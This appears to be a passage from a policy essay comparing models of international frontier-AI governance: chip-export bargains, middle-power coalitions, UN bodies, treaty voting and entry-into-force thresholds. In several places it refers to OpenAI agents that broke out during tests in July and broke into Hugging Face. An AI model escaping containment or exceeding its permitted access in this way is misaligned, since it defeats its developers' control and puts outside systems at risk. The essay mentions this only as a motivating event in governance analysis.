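*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) sets out the fullest version of this bargain and predates the summit. Cullen O'Keefe, a legal researcher who used to work at OpenAI, named his plan after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered help with peaceful nuclear technology alongside controls on its military use. Under the plan, members would regulate frontier AI at home according to common standards that address only catastrophic risks. The states that profit most from AI would share the benefits with the rest. Members would also coordinate export controls so that outsiders could not build the dangerous systems that members had agreed to regulate.

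Regulation would begin with the companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. A government could find the few developers able to train a frontier model by monitoring who uses the most. Evaluators would test each model for specific dangerous abilities, and the agreement would apply only to models that had them. Developers could release those models only with agreed safeguards, and some of the models would face tighter restrictions.

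A central organisation would publish the standards, and each member would write them into its own law. Inspectors from the organisation and from other member states would check compliance. O'Keefe takes the idea of members reviewing each other partly from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. A member that persistently fell short could be expelled, which would end its access to advanced chips and frontier models.

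*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a stricter exchange, a Secure Chips Agreement. A state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. One advantage is that a government would know exactly what it must do to get the chips.

The benefits need careful design because, as O'Keefe warns, members could quit and keep shared chips or model weights. Subsidised use of a model that runs on another country's servers avoids this problem, since the host can end access at once. But the allies lost this kind of access in June, and a benefit that can be withdrawn so easily gives less protection to the state that receives it.

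#### What the allies could withhold

The plan relies on a chip supply chain that outsiders cannot yet replace. O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe account for more than 90% of its value. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes 90% of advanced AI chips. Refusing to sell chips costs these countries revenue and gives customers a reason to develop their own, as China is doing. It also doesn't affect the chips that customers already have.

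Expulsion would be a serious threat to Spain or Kenya but not much of one to the United States, which has most of the developers that the rules are meant to restrain. If an American administration let its companies ignore the standards, the allies could respond only by withholding Taiwanese chips and Dutch chipmaking machines from a country that many of them rely on for defence. O'Keefe recognises part of this problem. He suggests procedures to check the "unilateral impulses of more powerful member states" and concedes that governments may go easy on their own national champions. But these procedures would work only if the strongest member accepted being outvoted.

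The United States would also have to regulate its own developers before it could ask other states to do the same. In September it chose a voluntary accord with those developers instead.

Such a coalition could divide its members into tiers, much as a Biden administration rule sorted the world into three groups for the export of powerful chips and model weights (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A small set of close allies faced almost no restrictions, countries under arms embargoes such as China and Russia stayed cut off, and most of the world fell in between. Germany was in the top group and Estonia in the middle one, although both belong to the European Union. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before it was due to take effect. A government asked to pass costly safety laws in return for chips would therefore have to consider whether a later administration would keep the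 offer.

China could divide the allies too. Fortune describes the G7's dependence on Chinese supply chains as the other great worry at Évian. If China answered a chip embargo by withholding rare earths, German and Japanese factories might suffer sooner than American AI companies, and their governments would come under pressure to leave the coalition.

#### Whether the rules would reach inside a laboratory

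O'Keefe's standards would cover frontier systems that companies develop as well as those they deploy. In principle, this includes models used only internally, because the state where the company works would enforce the rules. Depending on their details, the standards might not have caught OpenAI's July agents, which broke out during tests, because the most widely supported rule O'Keefe describes is to test a model before deployment. Monitoring companies that rent out computing power would also work poorly for Google, which trains models in its own data centres and would have to report on itself.

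*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* includes a more ambitious option, in which the United States and its allies carry out frontier training runs in a single public-private project. This would put allied officials inside the laboratory. It would also require American companies to give up, or at least share, their most valuable activity, which none of them offered to do in Évian.

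### Leaving China out

A coalition that excludes China cannot bind it. Jordan Ryan objects to Amodei's plan because verification needs "visibility where the risks actually sit", whereas a group of friends would be inspecting countries it already trusts. He also thinks rules lack legitimacy if the people who must follow them had no part in writing them. Ryan notes that Amodei mentions developing countries only once in his essay, as recipients of benefits the coalition might choose to hand out, although weak hospitals and poorly defended networks make many of them especially vulnerable.

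Exclusion might also speed up the race. But in the earlier example, with a safety floor of 0.9 and an enmity of 0.5, a chip embargo that left China trailing by 0.5 instead of 0.3 would deter it from overtaking and cut the risk of disaster from just over 40% to 10%.

But an embargo is a hostile act, so it could also raise enmity. If enmity rises to 0.7, China overtakes even from 0.5 behind. It has to give up more of its precautions to win from further back, so the risk is just over 60%, which is higher than with no embargo. With a gap of 0.5, the embargo increases the risk once enmity exceeds about 0.56. Nobody can measure these quantities for real countries, but anyone who favours exclusion has to believe that it will slow China down more than it alarms China. If that is only a guess, the case for the embargo is weak.

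Defenders of the coalition can reply that it could bargain better once it had standards and controlled the chips, and that it could admit China later. O'Keefe would admit most states that accept the commitments and leaves open whether non-democracies could join. He also says that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the plan unless China were a member. According to Ryan, Amodei treats universal participation as a longer-term aspiration.

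This reply has some merit, since a country that needs chips has more reason to accept inspectors than one that makes its own. But an offer from the coalition is worth most to China now, when members feel strong and see little need to make one. By the time they want China to join, they may have less to offer.

O'Keefe compares the coalition's export controls to COCOM, the committee through which Western states kept sensitive technology from the Soviet bloc. COCOM ended in 1994, and Russia was a founding member of the arrangement that replaced it. An embargo group can therefore be replaced by one that includes its former target, but this happened only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. A coalition on AI would do better to publish the terms for Chinese membership on the day it forms. If China believed the offer, it would have less to fear from losing the race, which corresponds to lower enmity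 in the model.

### The Call for Control

Middle powers have so far asked for rules rather than made them. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland, is the full text of the declaration that Finland and Norway launched on 21 September. It makes three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
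2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The figure of 22 countries in some reports is the number of signatures. At launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed, according to the President of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). There were more leaders than countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Eleven of the countries are European: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland, Spain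 and Moldova. The others are Australia, Canada, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya and South Africa. A day later the count was 21 countries and the Commission, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). By 30 October more than 30 political leaders had endorsed the text, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

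Neither the United States nor China signed, and Hindustan Times (2026) notes that Britain and France were also missing. The group therefore began without Britain, which has the most experienced government testers, and without France, the home of Mistral, Europe's best-known developer. Britain has worked separately with Norway, one of the initiators. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), signed on 12 November, the two governments plan to share practices for testing advanced models, but the statement creates no legal obligations.

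Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed because the risks cross borders and safeguards require international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. This is a good reason to want rules, but the Call gives companies no reason to follow them. It calls for "mandatory" testing by companies, which only a government can require, and sets no deadline or penalty. Pre-deployment testing would also have come too late for the July agents, unless "deployment" includes a company's own use of a model.

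Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, thinks seeking a global agreement wastes time because it would take years. He says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the European Union and the American government could already hold developers to account by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking. He expects the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end developers' irresponsible behaviour.

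Spielkamp is right that some signatories have powers they have not used, above all von der Leyen's Commission under the AI Act. But the Commission cannot prosecute an American executive, and Kenya has nothing like the Commission's powers. Europe can enforce its laws now and still negotiate with other countries, and a coalition of middle powers would be more credible if its largest member did both.

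### Access to a combined market

In a Project Syndicate essay summarised by PYMNTS, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members could gain more influence over companies by making access to their combined markets conditional on safety requirements. These would include mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent audits. Together these economies are roughly as large as that of the United States. But India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil were not among the original signatories of the Call, so the coalition would have to recruit countries that make up much of this combined market.

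An example with invented figures shows why a coalition's size matters. A developer sells $60 billion a year worldwide, half of it profit. A group of states requires tests that cost $0.2 billion a year and delay new models by two months. A delay in every country would reduce the developer's profit by $3 billion a year, spread evenly across its markets. The table gives the developer's yearly loss under each response.

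| Developer's response | Members buy 10% of its output | Members buy 25% of its output |
|---|---|---|
| Test before releasing the model anywhere | $3.2 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Stop selling to members | $3.0 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Test, but delay the release only for members | $0.5 billion | $0.95 billion |

If a coalition of states requires tests before a model is released anywhere, for example, the developer might abandon the coalition's market if it buys 10% of the developer's output but comply if it buys 25%. A united coalition might therefore be able to impose a condition that neither half could impose alone.

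If the rule covers only sales to members, the developer has the much cheaper option of releasing the model on time everywhere else and making members wait. People outside the coalition would then use an untested model for two months, and an agent that escaped could still reach a server in São Paulo or Seoul. To change what the developer does elsewhere, members have to make its conduct there a condition of selling to them.

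#### Who can hold out longer

If the developer refused to comply, both sides would be hurt. Members' companies would lose a leading model, while competitors in other countries kept it. In the example, the developer loses $7.5 billion in a year outside the market, or about $3.2 billion in the first five months. If it expects members to give in sooner than that, it will wait. The coalition must therefore be able to go without the model for longer than the developer expects.

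Italy tried something similar on a small scale in March 2023, when its data protection authority acted against OpenAI over privacy and the company switched off ChatGPT there. The service returned about four weeks later with an age check and clearer privacy information. One middle-sized country got the company to change its service, but the changes were easy to make. A two-month delay for every new model would be a much greater burden, and the models matter much more to businesses now than they did then.

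The American government could weaken the coalition by offering individual members what they want. A "trusted partners" scheme could do this well, since each government would have to choose between guaranteed access for its own companies and solidarity with the other members. Washington could also threaten tariffs. In the example, the coalition could shrink from 25% of the developer's sales to about 11% before the developer would find it cheaper to leave the coalition's market than to comply. The coalition would probably break up before that point, because each member that left would make the others doubt that the rest would stay.

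China could divide the group in a different way, by having its developers offer capable open-weight models to countries that had shut out American ones. Members would have to refuse these models too if they failed the tests, but this is hard to enforce because a developer that publishes its weights for free has few sales to lose, and border controls cannot stop downloads. Members could forbid companies to host or sell services based on such a model, which would reduce its use but not prevent a determined person from running it.

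#### Models that are not for sale

Conditions on market access can cover a model that a company uses only internally, if coalition members judge the company rather than the product. The European Union already does this with airlines, which it can ban from its airspace for their general safety record, whatever the condition of a particular plane. A coalition could likewise refuse to admit any product from a developer that does not let auditors check how it isolates and monitors agents during training. Under this condition, OpenAI could have lost customers in Europe and Asia over the July tests, even though it was not selling the model involved.

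Checking AI companies would be harder than checking airlines, whose planes land in the countries that inspect them. The coalition's auditors would have to enter American or Chinese laboratories, and either government could keep them out. An export order like the one in June, which covered foreign nationals inside the United States, could prevent a German or Indian auditor from examining an unreleased system. Members might have to rely on American auditors, such as METR, and require companies to pass on their reports. The companies that signed the White House accord in September have already accepted outside audits, so a coalition could ask for a copy of the results, which would be harder to refuse than an inspection.

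LaForge and Orr also want governments to pool resources for safety research, share testing facilities and set up common systems for reporting incidents. Shared testing is especially attractive now that Anthropic has reportedly kept a new model from Britain's institute. A developer can deny one country's testers access with little consequence, but refusing would be harder if those testers decided whether it could sell to a dozen countries. LaForge and Orr suggest that middle powers agree on an agenda and red lines in time for an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. No group of states has yet announced a joint condition for access to their markets.

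### Building a frontier model together

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) recommends that middle powers, which it calls "bridge powers", seek influence in a different way, by jointly developing a frontier model. Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the memo, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published.

They argue that states that adopt American or Chinese models become dependent on a government that can cut them off, while those that avoid these models fall behind economically and militarily. No middle power can afford to train a leading model alone, but a group can share the cost, since training costs the same however many people later use the model. The blueprint projects that the hardware for a leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025, and that the leading training run will cost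 $6.6 billion, up from about $0.5 billion.

Ten states could share those sums without much difficulty. However, the figures cover only one cluster and one training run, and Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that leading laboratories may undertake several such projects a year. They also warn that their method has significant limitations. They project that a training run in 2026 will cost $1.1 billion, but cite Amodei's forecast of $5 billion to $10 billion.

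Such a coalition would also start with far less computing power than the United States. By the blueprint's count, the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in October 2025, and the other six G7 members together had 79,000, or 7% as much. The European Union plans to have five large centres with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, which would narrow the gap if American capacity did not grow.

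The blueprint gives a more optimistic view of potential recruits. It finds that 87 of the 100 most cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes anyone born abroad who now works in California, so it measures how many researchers a joint project might appeal to rather than how many would join.

For several years, a joint laboratory would give its members nothing they could withhold as leverage. During that time it would depend on the United States, whose power it is supposed to balance, because American companies sell most of the chips. Abecassis and colleagues note this dependence in a footnote. The US government could split the partnership by selling chips only to members that left it, or it could let the partnership grow and ask for a say in its work.

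Members would control safety in their joint laboratory but not at OpenAI or DeepSeek. The blueprint suggests that a responsible project could influence these competitors indirectly, by attracting scarce researchers and so leading competitors to raise their own standards to keep them. Some researchers do care about safety standards, but this is a weak basis for a safety policy when the joint laboratory would also add a new competitor to the race.

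The blueprint would help most with strengthening a market condition, which it does not discuss in detail. A coalition with a good model of its own can manage longer without an American one, and a developer that knows this is less likely to wait for the coalition to give in. But the substitute only has to be good enough for most businesses. The blueprint reports that some open models nearly match closed ones in certain capabilities after about three months. It predicts that this gap will grow as governments restrict the publication of dangerous models, which is a reason for middle powers to maintain a reliable substitute, but a weaker reason to pay for a place at the frontier.

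### Preventing anyone from building superintelligence

A more drastic plan is for middle powers to prevent anyone, including the superpowers, from developing superintelligence. Its supporters start from the weakness of middle powers, as the blueprint does, but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that a middle power that can neither win the race nor stop it alone will probably side with a superpower and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty. Even then, it could lose everything if the superpower lost control of its AI, and it would have no influence over that. They conclude that middle powers should work together to stop the race. A state could not easily follow both plans, because it would be helping to build the most capable models while trying to stop their development.

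This plan deals with internal models most directly because it targets development rather than sale. The coalition would stop dangerous research at home, deny chips and computing power to states that continued it, and forbid its own people and companies to help them. States that cooperated would get supervised access to computing power and safe applications.

A coalition that included Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could greatly reduce the supply of new chips to both frontier states. A Dutch refusal to sell chipmaking machines would take effect slowly, but Taiwan could cut supply within months by withholding finished chips. Taiwan would also have the most to lose, because it would be giving up its most important industry and antagonising its protector. The United States could split the coalition by reminding Taiwan of this.

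An embargo would limit how fast American laboratories could grow, but they could keep training models on their existing chips, which are equivalent to more than a million H100s. A government that believed superintelligence was close, and that its chip supply was about to end, might well use the chips it had more quickly.

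## Rules set through the United Nations or another body open to all states

A body open to all states has a better claim to speak for everyone whom an escaped AI could harm than bilateral deals or coalitions, which leave out most countries by design. But no such body can yet tell a state or a company what to do about loss of control. To create one, governments would have to decide how much influence to give the United States and China, and whether the rules could take effect without them.

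### What the UN's bodies can do

In August 2025 the General Assembly established the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting where governments discuss AI policy. In February 2026 it appointed the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The members serve until February 2029 and write an annual report on existing research. They cannot inspect a laboratory or demand evidence from a company, and under the founding resolution they are to inform policy without prescribing it.

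The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, a few days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and will meet again in May 2027. On 15 December 2026, the General Assembly will hold an informal plenary on responsible AI to build political support for the May session, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* Neither meeting can create binding rules, and even a formal Assembly resolution on AI would only be a recommendation to governments. However, the Assembly can start treaty negotiations or adopt a finished treaty, which then binds the states that ratify it.

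In November governments had trouble agreeing even on a recommendation. The Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions and includes every UN member, approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States and the European Union had objected to the text. RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) reports that Russia wrote the draft, which supports the Panel and the Dialogue. The European Union had welcomed the Panel in February, so it probably objected to the wording or the sponsor rather than the Panel itself.

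The Security Council is the only UN organ that can impose duties on states without their consent. In 2004 it ordered every country to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists, so it could in principle order every country to regulate AI developers. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the Council held its first meeting focused on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, on 23 September 2026. But only 15 states sit on the Council, and the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its decisions.

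### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has set up an organisation outside the UN. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that promotes cooperation and aims to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The ministry's summary of the agreement mentions no power to bind members.

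The organisation's other stated aims include wider access to AI technology and services, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Before the signing, Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese foreign ministry official, said the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join (Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*). Voluntary guidelines could still matter if Chinese developers followed them, because those developers supply many of the open-weight models other members use.

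Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a global AI co-operation body (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed two weeks later (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said in Shanghai, "Every nation needs a seat at the table" (KBC, *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

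Although this organisation is open to all states, it includes China but not the United States, while an American-led coalition has the opposite gap. The two camps overlap a little, since Kazakhstan signed both the Shanghai agreement and the Call for Control that Finland and Norway launched in September.

A binding AI treaty open to countries around the world already exists, but it deals with problems other than loss of control. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in September 2024 (JURIST, *Council of Europe opens world's first global AI treaty for signature*, 2024). The treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). It lets each state choose how to apply those principles to private companies, and it exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing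 could interfere with the values the treaty protects. Its application to OpenAI's July tests would be open to dispute.

### Seats and votes for unequal states

The United States has one of the 193 votes in the General Assembly. It would be very unlikely to give a body that votes this way the power to stop an American company from training a model. Several existing organisations are open to all states but give some members a larger role than others.

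#### Reserved seats at the nuclear agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A board of 35 members makes most of its important decisions. Each year the outgoing board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member in each region with no member among those ten. In practice this fills 13 seats. The General Conference, which includes all members, elects the other 22 so that regions are fairly represented.

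Advanced states can therefore count on a seat, but each board member has one vote and nobody has a veto. In September 2005 the board voted 22 to 1 to find that Iran had broken its nuclear safeguards agreement. China and Russia, which could each have vetoed a similar resolution in the Security Council, were among the 12 members that abstained.

A board like this would suit middle powers that want influence over AI. The nuclear agency counts the production of raw materials such as uranium when it decides which states are advanced, and an AI agency could likewise count the production of chipmaking machines, which would help the Netherlands. The frontier states would like such a board much less, because they would have only two of the 35 votes and could be outvoted on a rule that only their own companies had to follow.

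#### Three categories at the aviation organisation

The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards for international flights. Every three years its assembly elects a 36-member council in three categories: states of chief importance in air transport, states that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and states elected so that every region is represented. Even the largest aviation powers have to win election. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it didn't get enough votes and lost its seat.

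An AI council could reserve one group of seats for states with frontier developers, another for states that supply chips, electricity or testing expertise, and the rest for regions. Singapore or the Netherlands would then have a seat because of what it contributes. It would be difficult to give a seat to Taiwan, a vital chip supplier that cannot join UN organisations because China claims it. The IAEA handles a similar problem by inspecting Taiwan's nuclear plants under an old arrangement that involves the United States.

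The aviation council can also change technical standards quickly. A standard adopted by a two-thirds vote takes effect without ratification by national parliaments, unless a majority of member states object. But a state that cannot comply need only notify the organisation that its own practice differs. This works fairly well in aviation because other countries can refuse to let an unsafe plane land. An AI agent that escapes from a state with a weaker testing standard, however, could enter computers in other countries without their permission.

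#### Double majorities in the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A two-thirds vote of its members can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, and the new limit binds every member, including those that voted against it. Under the original text, the two-thirds also had to account for at least half of the members' consumption of these chemicals. Since a 1990 revision, it has instead had to include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the other members, so neither group can impose a limit on the other. In practice, members have decided by consensus, but each group negotiates knowing that it could block a vote.

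A double majority would work differently for AI because there are only two frontier states. If a rule needed a majority of the frontier states and a majority of all other states, either frontier state could veto it. Negotiators could avoid this by enlarging the frontier group, for example to the ten states with the most compute. But six of those ten could then outvote the United States, which would give it a reason to stay out.

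Requiring different majorities for different questions could make the choice less stark. The frontier states could veto new duties but not findings on whether an incident had taken place or a test had met the agreed standard. The high seas treaty, which protects marine life outside national waters, already has different voting rules for different questions. According to allAfrica's *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP*, if members cannot reach consensus, they choose the location of the secretariat by a two-thirds vote, but rules for sharing the benefits of marine genetic resources need three-quarters.

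The voting threshold determines how many states it takes to block a decision. Africa has 22 of the high seas treaty's 104 members, too few to block a three-quarters vote. If every member voted, six more African countries would have to join before they could block a decision together. allAfrica notes that only members can vote at the first conference in January 2027, so 32 African states could have no vote on the rules on finance and reporting. A government that waits to see whether an AI treaty succeeds before joining would also risk having no vote on its early rules.

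### When a treaty takes effect

A treaty usually binds nobody until enough states have ratified it. Its entry-into-force clause, one form of participation threshold, defines what counts as enough. The clause can let a state block the whole treaty even if that state would have no veto on the treaty's council.

The simplest kind of entry-into-force clause requires only that a set number of states ratify the treaty. The high seas treaty took effect in January 2026, 120 days after the 60th state ratified it, though the United States has not joined, according to The Brussels Times' *WWF urges Belgium 'to put its money where its mouth is'*. A treaty on loss of control with the same clause could take effect even if none of the 60 states had a frontier developer.

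To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. This ensured that the treaty would cover most of that consumption from its first day. No single country could block it, because even the United States, the largest consumer, used less than a third. The treaty took effect on 1 January 1989, less than 16 months after negotiators adopted it.

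A clause based on shares can also cause a long delay. The Cape Town Agreement on the safety of fishing vessels needed 22 states with a combined 3,600 large vessels to take effect. It met both conditions only when Argentina joined in February 2026, bringing the total to 28 states and 3,754 vessels (Marine Technology News, *Argentina Accedes Cape Town Agreement, Entry into Force February 2027*, 2026). The agreement had enough states before it had enough vessels, and it will take effect nearly 15 years after its adoption. Two earlier treaties on the same subject, from 1977 and 1993, never took effect.

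The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 goes furthest, because it cannot take effect until 44 named states have all ratified it. These states had nuclear reactors and took part in the negotiations. In 2025 nine ratifications were still missing, including those of the United States, China, India and Russia, which had withdrawn its ratification in 2023. India objected to being on the list and blocked the text at the Geneva conference that had negotiated it, where every decision needed consensus. Australia then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3 despite India's objection, but the treaty still cannot take effect unless India ratifies it.

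The clause lists states by name because no nuclear power wanted to give up testing while a rival could continue, and it guarantees that none has to. The treaty has also had some effect without being in force. Its preparatory organisation already runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, and few countries have tested since 1996.

#### An AI treaty with a compute clause

An AI treaty could take effect once states with more than a certain share of the world's compute have ratified it. According to the Scientific Panel, the United States has 75% of the compute in the largest AI supercomputers, China has 15% and all other countries together have 10%.

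| Share required | Smallest group that could meet it | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20% | The United States alone, or China with over half of the others' compute | No single state |
| More than 25% | The United States alone | The United States |
| More than 80% | The United States with China, or with over half of the others' compute | The United States |
| More than 85% | The United States and China | The United States or China |
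| More than 90% | The United States, China and at least one other state | The United States, China, or all the others together |
| More than 95% | The United States, China and over half of the others' compute | The United States, China, or others with at least half of the 10% |

The United States has a veto because the clause requires more than 25% of compute, and all the other countries together have exactly 25%. If the clause said "at least 25%", the other countries could start without the United States, but only if every one of them with any compute joined.

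The United States has more than two-thirds of the compute, so under Montreal's two-thirds threshold it could bring the treaty into force without China, needing only ten small countries to reach the required number of ratifications. It would then have to slow its own developers while China, a close rival, carried on. The United States would therefore probably refuse to ratify first, and the treaty might never take effect even though China had no formal power to block it.

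A threshold above 85% removes this worry, since neither frontier state has to keep the rules until the other has joined. The drawback is that each can delay the treaty and ask for something in return for ratifying. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change gave Russia this kind of leverage. The treaty could take effect only when industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified. The United States, with about 36%, refused, so the treaty could not start without Russia, which had about 17%. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

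The same could happen to an AI treaty with a 95% threshold. Other states that together held half of the remaining compute could delay an agreement that both superpowers had accepted. This would give middle powers real influence, but they would get it by delaying safety rules.

Negotiators would also have to fix the shares of compute at a particular date. If America's share fell to 60%, China's rose to 25% and the others' to 15%, a clause requiring more than 85% would need a third country. The Montreal Protocol avoided such changes by using 1986 figures. But a clause with a fixed date gives no weight to a country whose developers reach the frontier later. Compute is also at best a rough guide to which states the rules must bind.

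A treaty could start in stages instead. The duty to report incidents could take effect once a few states had joined, and the duty to halt training only once members had more than 85% of the compute. The United States could then ratify without having to trust that China would follow, because the duty to halt training would not take effect until China had joined. This would give both states the assurance they need if the race has become a coordination problem.

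### An IAEA and a Non-Proliferation Treaty for AI

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposed an International AI Agency in his 2024 paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Like the IAEA, the agency would write safety standards, check whether members followed them, and help members benefit from the technology. These benefits would give countries without frontier developers a reason to join.

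Belfield's agency would monitor particular companies and data centres. He contrasts this with a proposed International AI Organisation, modelled partly on the aviation organisation, which would certify a whole country's regulation. Certifying countries would take fewer international staff, but it would rely on national regulators to know what happens inside a laboratory, which even OpenAI's leaders did not know in July.

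The agency would grow in steps. National AI safety institutes would test models and share their methods, governments would turn the best methods into common standards at summits, and the agency would then check whether companies kept their published promises. It would try out data centre audits last. The IAEA, founded in 1957, also grew slowly. Its early safeguards applied only to research reactors and small power reactors, and it did not have its model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s, more than a decade later. It now has 178 members. Belfield finds this encouraging, but AI can change a great deal in a decade.

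Belfield answers several criticisms of the comparison with nuclear energy. One is that governments agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons in 1957 but do not agree on the danger of frontier AI. He expected testing to supply the evidence of danger. He was partly right, since the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos helped bring the United States and China back to talks, but the two governments have not agreed on any safety rules. Another criticism is that software is intangible, while uranium is not. He replies that training a frontier model takes enormous, expensive hardware that inspectors can find. This is a good answer for training but not for a copied model, which someone could run on much less hardware in another country.

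The Secure Chips Agreement would support this agency by tying chip imports to certified regulation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly supports the IAEA by barring its members from exporting nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards apply to it. Belfield argues that enforcing the chips agreement would need only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, because they control the supply chain. Buyers could not easily stockpile chips and then leave, since new generations soon make old ones uncompetitive. The restriction would cover less than 1% of high-end chips, so most businesses would not notice it.

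Belfield admits that his plan could draw the same complaint as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which critics call unfair because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. The chips agreement would be fairer in principle, as any state could qualify by regulating its developers properly. But the countries that sell the chips would have a large say in the standards, and a buyer such as Saudi Arabia might suspect them of rejecting it for commercial reasons.

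Membership is a bigger problem. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies, because of US-China rivalry, China's anger over chip controls, and fear of Chinese spying. The IAEA, by contrast, had both the United States and the Soviet Union as founding members. An AI agency without China would be another coalition, even if it borrowed the IAEA's board and dual mission. Belfield points out that today's export controls give China no way to regain access to chips, while his agreement would at least set conditions, though China would have to believe that meeting them was enough.

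### A framework convention

States can also agree on general principles first and leave the difficult duties for later. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a discussion paper for the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation, proposes that states first sign a convention that sets out shared aims and a process for further talks. They would then negotiate separate protocols with specific commitments, and each state could decide which protocols to join.

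A protocol on safety would come early and would cover both AI weapons and loss of control. Each member would promise not to allow the development or use of any AI system on its territory that posed an unacceptable risk to the world, unless the international community had authorised it. The restrictions would depend on the risk:

| Assessed risk to the world | What the protocol would require |
|---|---|
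| Negligible | No common restrictions |
| Manageable | A licence, issued nationally but to global standards |
| Tolerable | Development and use only in a joint international laboratory |
| Unacceptable | No development anywhere until safeguards improve |

A political council, advised by a scientific commission, would set the boundaries between levels. An agency would write the licensing standards and monitor compliance, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. Only the joint laboratory would be allowed to train models above the limit for licensed companies.

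Cass-Beggs and colleagues compare the limits to those in nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 a year. Because nobody can calculate such a figure for an AI model, they suggest producing a range of estimates and acting on the most cautious. If the limit were one in 10,000 and experts put a model's yearly risk of catastrophe somewhere between one in a million and one in 100, the model would fail. As long as estimates vary this widely, the choice of experts would matter more than the limit, and governments would fight over seats on the commission as well as on the council.

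The proposal calls for decisions by a "legitimate and globally representative process", but it does not allocate the council's votes. Their allocation is the hardest part to negotiate. A council with these powers could move the most valuable work of OpenAI or DeepSeek into a laboratory that other countries partly controlled. The United States and China would want a veto over such a move, and most other governments would say that a process two states can block entirely is not representative.

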